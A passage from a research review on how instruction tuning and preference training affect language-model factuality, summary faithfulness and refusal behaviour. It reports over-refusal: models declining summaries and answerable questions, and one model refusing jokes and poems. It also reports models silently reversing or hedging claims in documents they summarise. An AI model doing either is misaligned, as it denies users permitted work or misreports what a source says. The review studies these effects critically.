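Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data penalize faithful summaries of harmful texts. If an annotator or judge model rejects a summary because it repeats a dangerous claim, DPO makes such summaries less likely, and the model may also become less likely to reproduce harmless errors. They do not report how many preference pairs were of this kind.

To test the role of safety training, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Tulu 3 data, once with the full set and once without the examples containing refusals, warnings or other cautious responses. They repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training the same. The table shows the gaps in points.

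| Training | Safety-related claims | Everyday facts and mathematics | Contested questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| Supervised, no safety data | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| DPO, all data | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| DPO, no safety data | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

They conclude that safety training is a primary driver of the gap on safety-related claims, which seems too strong. Removing the safety data cut this gap by 7.5 points, but about four fifths of it remained, and it still more than doubled during DPO. The removal had evidently eliminated much of the model's safety behaviour, because its average score on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4. The gap on everyday facts and mathematics was larger without the safety data. Something else in the preference data, or in DPO itself, must account for most of the increase.

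One possible explanation is an ordinary preference for true statements. Zahraei and colleagues gave the Tulu 3 reward model matched pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses. When the document contained a false everyday fact, the reward model scored the faithful response higher in only 23% of pairs. For mathematical errors, however, it scored the faithful response higher in most pairs, and in a second test with real model outputs it showed no significant preference on safety-related claims. These results are therefore weak evidence for either explanation.

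### Whether every altered summary is a fault

Zahraei and colleagues used artificial documents to make the false claims look as credible as possible. They also tested seven models on 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. When simply asked for a summary, the models changed the claim in 37% to 46% of cases. But only 2 of 4,592 responses, including those in which the model reasoned first, silently reversed it. Most of the changes were hedges. The high rate of reversals in Tulu 3 70B is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would reverse the claim in an ordinary post.

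Some of these hedges may not be faults. The judge's instructions count a summary as unfaithful if it adds "according to the document" or replaces "confirmed" with "claims", but many careful writers would make these changes when reporting a doubtful source. The judge applied its rules consistently, agreeing with the majority of five human annotators on whether a summary was faithful in all 100 cases they checked. However, the annotators used the same rules, and all the cases came from one model.

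Correcting a claim can also protect readers. One document recommends that babies sleep on their stomachs, which raises the risk of sudden infant death, and a parent might act on a faithful summary. Zahraei and colleagues accept this concern when users ask for advice. For summaries, they want the model to report the claim and add a correction separately, which warns the parent and still shows what the document recommends.

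However, the score penalizes an open refusal as much as a silent reversal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, 32.3 points, but on safety-related documents it refused 46.6% of requests and silently reversed only 1.3%. A refusal is unhelpful to someone who needs the summary, but it doesn't mislead them.

Stricter instructions can even stop a model from giving the best kind of answer, which reports a prejudiced claim and adds a disclaimer. Gemma 3 12B often answered this way. With instructions to add no knowledge or judgment of its own, it stopped adding disclaimers, and its rate of faithful summaries on such claims fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

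### Blaming the supervised data

Most of Tulu 3 70B's gap appeared after supervised tuning. The gap was 4.2 points at the end of that stage and 31.4 at the end of training, so even a perfect set of supervised responses might have left most of it in place. So when a finished chat model misreports documents, its instruction data may not be the main cause. The results of Han and colleagues and the paired comparisons of De Marez and colleagues cannot show which training stage produced the difference, because they compare base models with finished ones.

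Supervised tuning also contributed to the gap, accounting for 9.7 of the final 21.8 points in the run with the full Tulu 3 data. How much of the gap came from DPO depended on both the model and the question. When Zahraei and colleagues asked for a one-sentence answer about the document's conclusion instead of a summary, the gap fell from 26.3 points after supervised tuning to 23.2 after DPO in Tulu 3 8B, but rose from 13.0 to 35.1 in the 70B model. When they asked whether the document supported or contradicted the claim, DPO added little to either model's gap, which rose from 28.2 to 31.4 points in the 8B model and from 34.1 to 37.5 in the 70B model.

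Zahraei and colleagues do not report the gap for any base model, so even the gap after supervised tuning may not come from the supervised data. The closest measurement they report is how often each checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B gives a higher score to a faithful summary than to an unfaithful one. On safety-related claims, this preference was stronger in the base model than in the finished one, and it dropped sharply at DPO. This again suggests that later training is the cause, but only for one model.

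A clean test would apply the same preference training to several supervised checkpoints that differ only in their data. Zahraei and colleagues instead kept the supervised checkpoint of Tulu 3 8B and repeated DPO with 1,119 pairs in which the preferred response was a faithful summary of a claim the model should reject. The gap was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the released DPO model. So developers can halve the gap without changing the supervised data, although the researchers did not measure the effect on the model's safety or other abilities.

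## Whether tuned models are less factual than their base models

Direct comparisons of instruction-tuned models with their base models give mixed results on which are more factual. Base models have done much better in some tests of recall, while tuned models often do better in tests that penalize false or unsupported answers.

### Recall without a document

Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, report a large loss of factual recall in one recent model family. They entered a competition in which a model with at most 32 billion parameters has to complete facts from memory, such as the area of a lake, the neighbours of a country or the city where somebody died. The rules forbade search and further training. Nearly a fifth of the questions have no answer, for instance because the person is still alive, and the correct response to these is empty.

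To choose a model, Khalil and Mourad first ran a quick test on 100 areas. They gave each base model unfinished sentences to complete, such as "The area of Lake Victoria is". They gave the tuned version the same sentences and also queried it through its chat interface. Each model answered several times, and its most frequent answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true area. The last column of the table comes from the competition itself and shows how much the score fell when the tuned weights replaced the base weights and the rest of the system stayed the same.

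| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion | Right answer in any sample, base → tuned | Loss in full competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 → 0.69 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 → 0.47 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.000 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.016 |

The tuned Gemma 3 models did badly with both prompts, so the choice of prompt doesn't explain their loss. But tuning doesn't always cause such a loss. Gemma 2 27B, which is the same size as the larger Gemma 3 model, lost only eight questions in a hundred, which could be chance, and lost nothing in the full competition. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the loss depends on the particular tuning run.

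Their headline scores show a bigger gap, with 0.684 for the base version of Gemma 3 27B and 0.568 for the tuned one. However, the tuned model answered through a different system, using its chat interface with prompts and checks built for it, and this accounts for about 0.03 of the gap. The tuned model did better with the completion system designed for the base model, so that design does not seem to have put it at a disadvantage.

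Khalil and Mourad take the fall from 0.95 to 0.69 as a sign that the tuned model forgot facts, but the model may only produce them less often. A model that gives the right answer in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of giving it at least once in ten attempts. If the rate drops to 2%, that chance falls to 18%, although the model can still produce the answer.

Counting a problem as solved if any of many attempts is right may also favour base models more generally. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) gave each model 20 attempts at a set of school-level mathematics problems. The base version of Llama 3 70B solved 95.4% of them at least once, and the tuned version 91.5%.

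There is some evidence from model activations that tuning leaves stored facts in place. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, located the activations that lead Llama 3.1 8B to judge a statement true or false. The locations were almost identical before and after tuning, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. But judging whether a statement is true is easier than recalling the fact unaided, so tuning could still have weakened the model's recall.

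### Losses and gains on individual questions

Average accuracy can hide forgetting if a model loses some facts and gains others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore compared base and tuned models question by question in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They counted how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many changed from wrong to right.

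Most of the questions were multiple-choice, so guessing alone produces some changes. If a model is right on a share *a* of questions with k options, and guesses evenly when it does not know, lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of its answers. The expected share of losses due to luck is then

(1 − a before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a after).

With four options and 70% accuracy both times, this is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3% of all questions. Harmon and colleagues subtracted this amount from the losses and made the same correction to the gains. The table gives the corrected percentages for two models.

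| Subject group | Qwen 2.5 7B, lost | Qwen 2.5 7B, gained | Llama 3.1 8B, lost | Llama 3.1 8B, gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 15.0 | 7.5 | 20.6 | 10.8 |
| Culture | 16.5 | 5.2 | 25.3 | 3.9 |
| Liberal arts | 6.6 | 5.7 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Science and technology | 5.4 | 11.9 | 5.9 | 15.1 |
| Mathematics | 4.2 | 19.0 | 7.3 | 19.3 |
| All groups | 8.2 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 11.4 |

The group names "knowledge" and "culture" are misleading, so the heavy losses in those groups are not clear evidence of factual forgetting. The knowledge group includes object counting and a reading-comprehension test as well as general facts. The culture group consists of judging sentences about sport and recommending films. The liberal arts and science groups, which cover subjects such as history, law and anatomy, are closer to what most people would call factual knowledge. In those groups, the tuned models' gains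 roughly matched or exceeded their losses.

These gains are uncertain too. Nearly all the liberal arts and science questions come from MMLU. The tuned models wrote out their reasoning before answering these questions, while the base models saw solved examples and answered directly, so some of the gain may come from reasoning. The models also sampled their answers with some randomness, so the same model would give some different answers if run twice, and the correction covers only blind guesses.

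*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tested how well models know real-world statistics, found that tuned models equalled or beat their base models in every family it compared. This included the Gemma 3 27B pair, though its results varied by area. But all the models did poorly, so there was little knowledge for tuning to damage.

### Tests in which tuning helps

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared base and tuned models on two tests of hallucination. TruthfulQA consists of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. FaithDial tests whether a model's conversational replies are supported by a text it is given. The study covered 37 models from five families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters.

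Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that tuning reduces hallucination. The difference was statistically significant on both tests when measured by a GPT-4 judge and by Critic, a classifier trained to spot unfaithful replies. On FaithDial, it was not significant on two measures of word overlap or similarity in meaning.

The paper gives p-values for these comparisons but not the average improvement. A low p-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but even a very small improvement can produce one when measured across many answers. The better scores may also come partly from models declining to answer. Kulkarni and colleagues noticed that Gemma models often did this, which raised their scores from GPT-4 and Critic. Declining to answer reduces false statements without showing that a model knows more.

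Kulkarni and colleagues set out to recheck the older idea that tuning reduces hallucination. They cite, among others, the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on written demonstrations and then on human preferences. But Khalil and Mourad cite the same paper for the concern that tuning can impair other abilities.

Tuning may also change how firmly a model holds a belief. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained probes to read from a model's activations whether it treats a statement as true, false or neither. They then put another statement in front of it, in the form "Given x, P", and checked whether the model still treated P as true. The stability of a belief P is

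number of statements x after which P stays above the belief threshold ÷ number of statements x tested,

where x ranges over everything else in the subject area that the model does not consider false. If a model believes that Oslo is in Norway but drops below the threshold after a quarter of the other statements, the belief has a stability of 0.75.

Dies and colleagues compared 12 base models with their tuned versions on the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. The tuned model's beliefs were more stable on average in 28 of the 36 comparisons. But each comparison included only statements that both versions believed, so it excluded any fact that the model stopped believing during tuning. Dies and colleagues point out that a false belief can also be stable.

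Higher stability also does not guarantee that a model will keep a correct answer when challenged. Yao and colleagues found that tuned checkpoints gave up correct answers more often than base models when a user objected. Adding a neutral statement evidently tests something different from expressing disagreement.

### The same models can rank differently

If tuning makes a model decline more questions, the model may recall fewer facts when asked but also make fewer false statements. Khalil and Mourad's test of areas would then favour the base model, while a test that penalized only false answers would favour the tuned one. Neither test would measure whether the model can stay faithful to a document.

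An older comparison shows how much the scoring rule can matter. In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) gave base and tuned models questions with passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and instructed them to extract the answer or write "NO-RES" if the passages did not contain it. A response counted as accurate if it contained the reference answer. With one passage per TriviaQA question, the base version of Llama 2 7B scored 55.9%. The chat version scored 32.6% without its chat template and 23.4% with it.

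By this measure, tuning badly damaged the model's use of documents. However, the base model often gave correct answers that were not in the passages, so it must have relied on its parametric knowledge, against the instructions. A model that correctly wrote "NO-RES" when the passages lacked the answer received no credit for accuracy. The tuned model was less accurate about the world but correctly wrote "NO-RES" more often, though still only about 30% of the time with one passage.

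The set-up also penalized the tuned models for long replies, which they wrote when they used their chat templates. Cuconasu and colleagues allowed only 15 tokens for answers to Natural Questions, so a polite introduction could use up most of the allowance before the answer. The base models still scored higher after the researchers removed the instruction to write "NO-RES", so refusals explain at most part of the gap.

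### No prompt suits both models equally

Giving a base model and its tuned version the same prompt usually puts one of them at a disadvantage, because base models do best with a pattern to continue and tuned models with a direct request in their own chat format. Harmon and colleagues tested some base models specialized for code with the prompts they used for tuned models. The code models appeared to have forgotten a great deal, largely because their answers were hidden inside code they generated. When the prompt included solved examples, much of the apparent forgetting disappeared.

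Solved examples in a prompt can distort a test of how a model behaves by default. A few careful, truthful answers in a TruthfulQA prompt may encourage the model to be careful and truthful. Harmon and colleagues therefore left TruthfulQA out of all comparisons that involved a base model. Kulkarni and colleagues' result on that test is harder to interpret because a base model's score depends heavily on how the researcher gets it to answer questions.

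The best available remedy is to try several prompts on each model, as Khalil and Mourad did. Their result for Gemma 3 is more convincing because the tuned model did badly with both its own kind of prompt and the base model's. It would be stronger still if they had also let the tuned model recall related facts before giving an area. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues found in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) that such prompts can recover many answers. On questions about medical codes, the tuned model DeepSeek-V3 trailed DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason, by 23.7 points. The gap was 7.5 points when the prompt told both models to work through the hierarchy of codes first.

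### Several training stages behind one comparison

Released tuned models have usually been through several training stages, and even a base model may have been trained on instruction data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that in the final phase of pretraining for the OLMo 2 base model, 11% to 17% of the mixture came from FLAN, a collection of instruction data. Comparing base and tuned OLMo 2 therefore misses any effect those examples had on the base model.

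Training stages can have opposite effects even when they share data. *Olmo 3* reports that training a supervised reasoning model further on the preferred responses from a set of preference pairs lowered its scores on every test. DPO, which used the same preferred responses together with the rejected ones, improved the model.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast in factual recall. They trained Qwen3 8B on questions about rare facts that it could not answer, then tested it on questions about common facts that it had also failed to answer. The two sets covered different kinds of relation, so the model could not simply reuse what it had learned. It answered 10.1% of the test questions correctly after reinforcement learning and 0.96% after supervised tuning on the same data. A gap in recall between two released models could therefore come from the training method rather than the facts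 in the data.

Public checkpoints from each training stage help narrow down the cause. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a study of how models track information in the prompt, the base version of OLMo 2 7B failed to recall that information 194 times in 400. Failures fell to 58 after supervised tuning, 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came with supervised tuning, whereas most of the unfaithful summaries that Zahraei and colleagues found in Tulu 3 70B came with later stages. But each stage changed both the data and the method, so these differences still cannot be attributed to the content of the responses.

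### A comparison that would isolate the targets

To isolate the effect of the facts in the tuning data, researchers would need to tune two copies of the same base model, each in a single stage, on target responses that differ only in their factual content. For a question about when the Eiffel Tower opened, both responses might give the year and add one sentence. In one set, that sentence would state the number of rivets, which the base model can't recall. In the other, it would state a fact the model can recall, such as the tower's location, at the same length. Both sentences would be true, and the two sets would have the same instructions, formatting, number of claims and share of refusals.

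Comparing both tuned models with the base model would then separate the effect of unfamiliar facts from other causes of lost accuracy. If accuracy on old facts fell by 10 points after tuning on familiar targets and by 12 after tuning on unfamiliar ones, the difference in facts would account for only 2 points. The other 10 would come from tuning itself or from the way the test elicits answers. Comparing the base model with only the model tuned on unfamiliar targets would show a 12-point loss, but not how much of it came from the unfamiliar facts.

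Such close control is feasible with open models. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of whether a model's outputs reveal what it was trained on, ran the full post-training of OLMo 2 on two versions of the model. The training data were byte-for-byte identical at every stage, and the settings differed only in file names and the starting model. A test of target responses would keep the starting model the same and change the data. Experiments that vary only the share of known claims come close to this design.

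The researchers would also have to measure recall, false claims and faithfulness to a document separately, with prompts suited to each model, and repeat the training with different random seeds.

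## Changing target responses to fit what the model knows or was given

The closest existing experiment to that design comes from work on knowledge-aligned tuning, in which the base model already knows every factual claim in the target responses. Becker and colleagues apply this definition only to claims that the model has to supply itself, not to facts stated in the prompt. Knowledge-aligned tuning changes the target responses, whereas self-distillation and freezing weights change how the model learns from them.

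Nobody can list what a base model knows, so every method relies on a substitute for such a list. Some methods have the base model write the targets, and others test each claim in existing targets.

### Targets written by the base model

A base model seems unlikely to state facts it hasn't learned, so its own responses might make safe tuning targets. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) came to this idea through a pilot experiment in *FLAME*. They had the base model Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents in the prompt. They tuned a copy of the model on each set, then tested both copies without documents on another 183 people.

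| How the base model wrote the targets | Its own FActScore when writing this way | FActScore after tuning | True and false claims per biography after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 39.1 | 37.9 | 13.4 and 21.8 |
| With retrieved documents | 55.4 | 35.7 | 13.5 and 23.7 |

The documents made the targets more accurate but the tuned model slightly less accurate. The gap of 2.2 points on 183 people could be chance, but the effect was much larger with DPO. When the model wrote the preferred biographies with documents and the rejected ones without them, the score fell to 23.5. When it wrote both without documents and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred, the score rose to 41.6. Lin and colleagues infer that the documents had introduced facts that were new to the model.

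Their method, FLAME, builds the supervised data in three steps:

1. A tuned model decides whether each instruction needs a factual answer.
2. If it doesn't, as with a request for a story about a pig on the moon, the human response stays.
3. If it does, the base model writes ten responses, guided by the five most similar instructions and their human responses.

With Llama 2 70B and 3,200 human-written examples, this method raised the biography score from 44.7 to 49.5. The number of false claims per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, and the number of true ones from 21.1 to 19.9. On two broader sets of factual questions, the score rose by 2.8 points on one and fell by 0.2 on the other. A second stage added preference pairs chosen for factuality. The final model scored 47.9 on biographies, compared with 42.3 after ordinary tuning and DPO, and a judge model rated the two about equally helpful.

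FLAME's weakness is that base models also make up facts. In the tower example, the model gives a different number of rivets each time. Training on these responses would teach it the kind of blind guess that Kang and colleagues describe.

Evidence Rewrite, by Becker and colleagues, is meant to fix this. It checks the base model's drafts against Wikipedia, and a language model then writes the target from the supported claims, or a refusal if too few are left to answer the question. This removes most invented numbers, but a lucky guess passes the check even if the model could not repeat it.

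### Targets tested claim by claim

The other methods start from the original response and remove the claims that the base model doesn't seem to know. UNIT, by Wu and colleagues, uses the probabilities that the base model gives to the words of each claim. At every token, it collects the model's most likely alternatives, and a second model judges whether each one means the same as the original, contradicts it or does neither. The model's confidence at that token is

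probability of alternatives with the same meaning ÷ probability of alternatives that have the same meaning or contradict it.

The uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus the product of these confidences. Suppose the model gives the correct number of rivets a probability of 0.2, each of two wrong numbers 0.3, and wordings that say something else 0.2. Its confidence in the correct number is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. If its confidence in every other token is 1, the claim has an uncertainty of 0.75. The calculation excludes the unrelated wordings so that doubt about phrasing doesn't count as doubt about the fact.

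UNIT removes the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset, and a language model writes new responses from the remaining claims. The cut-off is relative, so UNIT removes a quarter of the claims whether the base model knows nearly all of them or hardly any.

Wu and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B each on eight mixtures of human-written data. UNIT raised factual precision in every case. On the largest set without general-purpose examples, Llama's precision on biographies rose from 50% to 71%, and Qwen's from 50% to 54%. But a judge told to ignore errors found Llama's answers less informative in every comparison, while it found Qwen's more informative in 11 of 16.

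Recall Rewrite, Becker and colleagues' main method, tests whether the base model can recall a claim when asked. For each claim that depends on knowledge, GPT-5 mini writes five questions, and the base model answers each one twice. GPT-5 mini then labels each of the ten answers as supporting the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it. The claim counts as known if

- at least two of the questions get a supporting answer, and
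- no more than two of the questions get a contradicting answer.

GPT-5 mini then removes the unknown claims from the response, or replaces the whole response with a refusal if too little is left.

The rule is stricter than it may look. Suppose every answer either supports or contradicts the claim, and the model is right with the same probability each time. The claim then passes only if both answers are right for at least three questions. Its chance of passing is 95% if the model is right 90% of the time, 48% if the model is right 70% of the time, and 10% if the model is right half the time.

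Badly worded questions can also lead the method to remove a claim that the model knows. One target stated that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. The base model gave the right year in nine of ten answers, but the questions also asked for the city, and it named the wrong city for three of them, so the rule rejected the claim. Of the 8,199 claims that the method removed, 19% had no contradicting answer and failed because too few answers supported them.

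If a user asks about the Eiffel Tower without supplying a document, the four methods would treat the two extra claims from the first section differently.

| Method | Height of 324 metres (known but outdated) | 2.5 million rivets (true but unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | The base model probably writes it | The base model may write any number |
| UNIT | Keeps it | Removes it |
| Evidence Rewrite | Removes it if Wikipedia gives 330 metres | Keeps it only if the base model happens to write it |
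| Recall Rewrite | Keeps it | Removes it |

UNIT and Recall Rewrite both keep false beliefs, because they check targets against the model and not against the world.

### A comparison on the same prompts

Becker and colleagues tested all four methods on 3,468 prompts from OASST1, with Qwen3-4B as the base model. Under the Recall Rewrite rule, the model knew 79.4% of the claims that depended on knowledge. Removing the rest cut the average response from 18.5 claims to 16.5, and 302 responses became refusals.

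They then tested the tuned models on 500 biographies and on 500 questions about varied subjects. The numbers of unsupported claims below are approximate because they are calculated from the number of supported claims and the precision.

| Targets | Varied subjects: supported | Precision | Biographies: refusals | Supported | Unsupported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 8,059 | 76.6% | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
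| FLAME | 7,882 | 73.0% | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNIT | 8,111 | 81.2% | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 7,842 | 80.1% | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 | 84.2% | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |

Fine-tuning with FLAME did no better than fine-tuning on the original responses. The method may need a larger base model, since Llama 2 70B's responses presumably contain less made-up information than those of a model with 4 billion parameters.

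UNIT improved precision on both tests with almost no loss of supported claims, so a model can become more factual without becoming less informative. Recall Rewrite had the highest precision but lost many true claims. On biographies, it made about 2,500 fewer true claims and 4,100 fewer false ones than UNIT. That is an improvement if a false claim does more than 0.6 times as much harm as a true one does good. On varied subjects, it made about 2,000 fewer true claims but only 700 fewer false ones, so a false claim would have to do more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a true one does good for Recall Rewrite to be better.

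Later training stages can achieve similar results. Becker and colleagues also applied Recall Rewrite to the base model of OLMo 3 7B and compared it with the developers' own checkpoints. On varied subjects, the Recall Rewrite model had a precision of 82.7%, compared with 78.5% for the final checkpoint. On biographies, the final checkpoint did better, with 4,860 supported claims at 51.8% precision against 3,730 at 47.3%, though it also refused more often (229 times against 120). The official chat version of Qwen3-4B also made more true claims than the Recall Rewrite model, at higher precision and with about as many refusals. These official models had far more training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the targets, but it does show that a small model can be more accurate than the Recall Rewrite model while making more true claims.

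### How much of the gain comes from refusing

Becker and colleagues also compared the biographies person by person, which lets us divide the difference between ordinary tuning and Recall Rewrite into two parts.

| People | Fewer true claims | Fewer false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 248 whom only the Recall Rewrite model declined to write about | 1,400 | 5,100 |
| 248 whom both models wrote about | 1,100 | 1,900 |

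Refusals avoided between three and four false claims for each true claim they lost, while shorter answers avoided fewer than two. Refusals also explain most of the Recall Rewrite model's 20-point gain in precision over the ordinary model. If we leave out the people the Recall Rewrite model declined to write about, the ordinary model's precision rises from 36% to about 49%. On the remaining people, the Recall Rewrite model reached 56%. So about 12 of the 20 points come from declining to write about some people and about 8 from better answers.

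The choice was mostly good because, for 224 of the 248 people, fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. It was mostly right about only one person, the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

The refusals were less accurate on varied subjects. The Recall Rewrite model refused 55 times, and in eight of those cases at least 70% of the ordinary model's claims were true. For example, it declined to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, although all 21 of the ordinary model's claims about the drug were correct.

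### Varying the share of known claims

The methods compared differ in several ways, so Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims while keeping the prompts the same. Each version of the training data had 1,777 ordinary responses and 302 refusals. Depending on the version, all, half or none of the knowledge-dependent claims in the ordinary responses were known to the model.

| Known claims in training | Varied subjects: refusals | Precision | Biographies: refusals | Supported | Precision |
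|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 | 84.7% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 45 | 78.7% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 22 | 79.0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Becker and colleagues found higher precision only when all the claims were known. Going from none to half made no real difference on either test, although they conclude that more known claims lead to higher precision. Going from half to all also raised refusals on biographies from 13 to 214, even though the training data contained the same number of refusals.

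A likely reason is that only the first version separates questions the model can answer from questions it should refuse. In the other two, ordinary responses also contain claims the model doesn't know, so a lack of knowledge doesn't reliably indicate when to refuse. Kang and colleagues found the same with short answers, where refusals worked only if they were paired with the questions the model could not answer.

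The experiment therefore supports the idea that training on targets with unknown claims makes a model answer when it should refuse. It is weaker evidence that known claims make the answers themselves more accurate, because a model that declines to write about the 214 people it knows least about will look more precise anyway. Length probably doesn't explain the result, since the fully known targets were the longest, averaging 16.5 claims against 12.6 for the fully unknown ones. The result also comes from a single base model and dataset.

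A further test of the Recall Rewrite rule gives better evidence on the answers. In this test, each version of the training data contained 100 refusals.

| What a claim needed to count as known | Biographies: refusals | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual rule | 66 | 2,989 | 43.9% |
| No contradicting answers | 40 | 2,802 | 49.3% |
| Two supporting answers to each of three questions | 65 | 3,198 | 49.8% |

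Both stricter rules raised precision by more than five points without increasing refusals. With the last rule, the model also made slightly more true claims. So removing doubtful claims from the targets seems to improve the answers as well as the refusals, though each row comes from a single training run.

The first row also shows how much the number of refusals in the training data matters. With the usual rule and 302 refusals, the model refused to write 252 biographies and reached 56.2% precision. With 100 refusals, it refused 66 and reached 43.9%.

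### Refusal training and over-refusal

Some methods train refusals directly. In the usual procedure, as Wu and colleagues describe it, developers ask the model questions, grade its answers, and tune it to express confidence on the questions it got right and doubt on those it got wrong. R-Tuning, from 2023, trains the model to express doubt as a refusal. Later methods train it to give a numerical confidence or use words such as "probably". Unlike training on invented terms, these methods require developers to find out which real questions the model cannot answer.

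The main risk is over-refusal, where the model declines questions it could have answered. Becker and colleagues measured it with UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The refusal rate on answerable questions can be calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Type of unanswerable question | Unanswerable questions refused, ordinary → Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions refused | Accuracy |
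|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a false premise | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% | 72.6% → 70.8% |
| About an invented concept | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% | 66.1% → 69.9% |
| A real question with an invented noun put in | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% | 63.3% → 65.9% |

Recall Rewrite refused more of the unanswerable questions on all three tests, but also about twice as many of the answerable ones. Becker and colleagues emphasize that it had the best F1 score, which combines how many unanswerable questions a model refuses with how many of its refusals are justified. Accuracy, which unlike F1 gives credit for attempting answerable questions, improved on only two of the tests, and by less than four points.

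The model also refused tasks that need no facts. On a test of following precise instructions, it declined 30 of 541 prompts, most of them requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. These refusals account for its entire drop in score on that test.

The cause seems to lie in the training data. Of the 302 refusals that GPT-5 mini wrote, 114 replaced responses that had lost a quarter or less of their knowledge-dependent claims. Seven replaced responses that had lost no claims, including the response to a simple logic puzzle about pizza. Code made up 31% of the refusals but only 14% of the other responses. A rule against refusing when every claim is known would remove the seven worst cases, but not most of the others.

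A second version of UNIT keeps the original response instead of deleting claims or refusing to answer, and adds a list of the claims about which the base model is uncertain so that users can check them. The tuned models learned to list claims that were uncertain by UNIT's measure, with a balanced accuracy of 57% to 72%, where chance is 50%. But they were hardly better than chance at listing false claims, at 50% to 55%. Even the best possible cut-off on the uncertainty scores would rarely have exceeded 65% on false claims, because false claims often have low uncertainty scores and true claims often have high ones.

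### Removing examples that don't match their documents

If a model is meant to answer from documents, its target responses should match the documents in the prompt. Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Listen to the Context* with ClimateGPT, a climate science model based on Llama 2. When the model was given retrieved passages in the prompt, they supported only 30% of its claims. When it answered without seeing the passages, 25% of its claims still matched them, so it was barely using the passages it was given.

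The researchers measured how well the targets in the tuning data matched their own documents.

| Tuning examples | Number | Claims supported by the document |
|---|---|---|
| Senior experts, with passages | 74 | 93% |
| Experts, with passages | 403 | 52% |
| Non-experts, text to work on in the prompt | 1,160 | 90% |
| Non-experts, open questions with passages | 2,368 | 43% |

In the worst group, which was also the largest, the writers had given only the web addresses of their sources, and a program later picked the passage that seemed most relevant. The model was therefore trained on many targets whose support was in the source but outside that passage. In the second group, the experts had supplied passages only for their most important claims.

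When Thulke and colleagues retrained the model without the non-experts' examples that had added passages, support rose from 30% to 57%. Support fell to 49% when they also removed the examples that came with a text to work on, so faithful examples help even when their text is part of the user's request. Removing open questions that had no passages made little difference.

A different program for detecting unsupported text confirmed the improvement: the share of fully supported responses rose from 6% to 34%. On a separate set of questions about climate policy, support rose from 44% to 58%. The exact percentages are less certain because the scoring program agreed with experts on 94% of the responses they called faithful but only 30% of those they called unfaithful, and the experts' labels were unreliable. The retraining also removed about 1,000 faithful examples that had irrelevant passages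 added, so it did not isolate the effect of unfaithful targets.

A model may be able to answer from memory, so even a target response that is faithful to the document may not teach the model to use the document. Goyal and colleagues therefore selected examples that require it.

Developers can also keep unfaithful examples and label them. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, disabled 100 attention heads that copy information from the context, which made a model produce realistic unfaithful answers. They then trained on faithful and unfaithful answers together, with a special token before each answer to mark which kind it was. In use, the model computes its scores for the next token once with each marker, and the final score is

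1.2 × score with the "faithful" marker − 0.2 × score with the "unfaithful" marker.

For Llama 2 7B, the average share of supported statements across five tests rose from 73.0% with ordinary tuning to 82.4%. But on three of the five, the answers matched the reference answers less well. On one of these, they covered 42.1% of the reference's claims, down from 47.9%. Here too, the model seems to have become more faithful partly by saying less.

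### Writing targets from a source text

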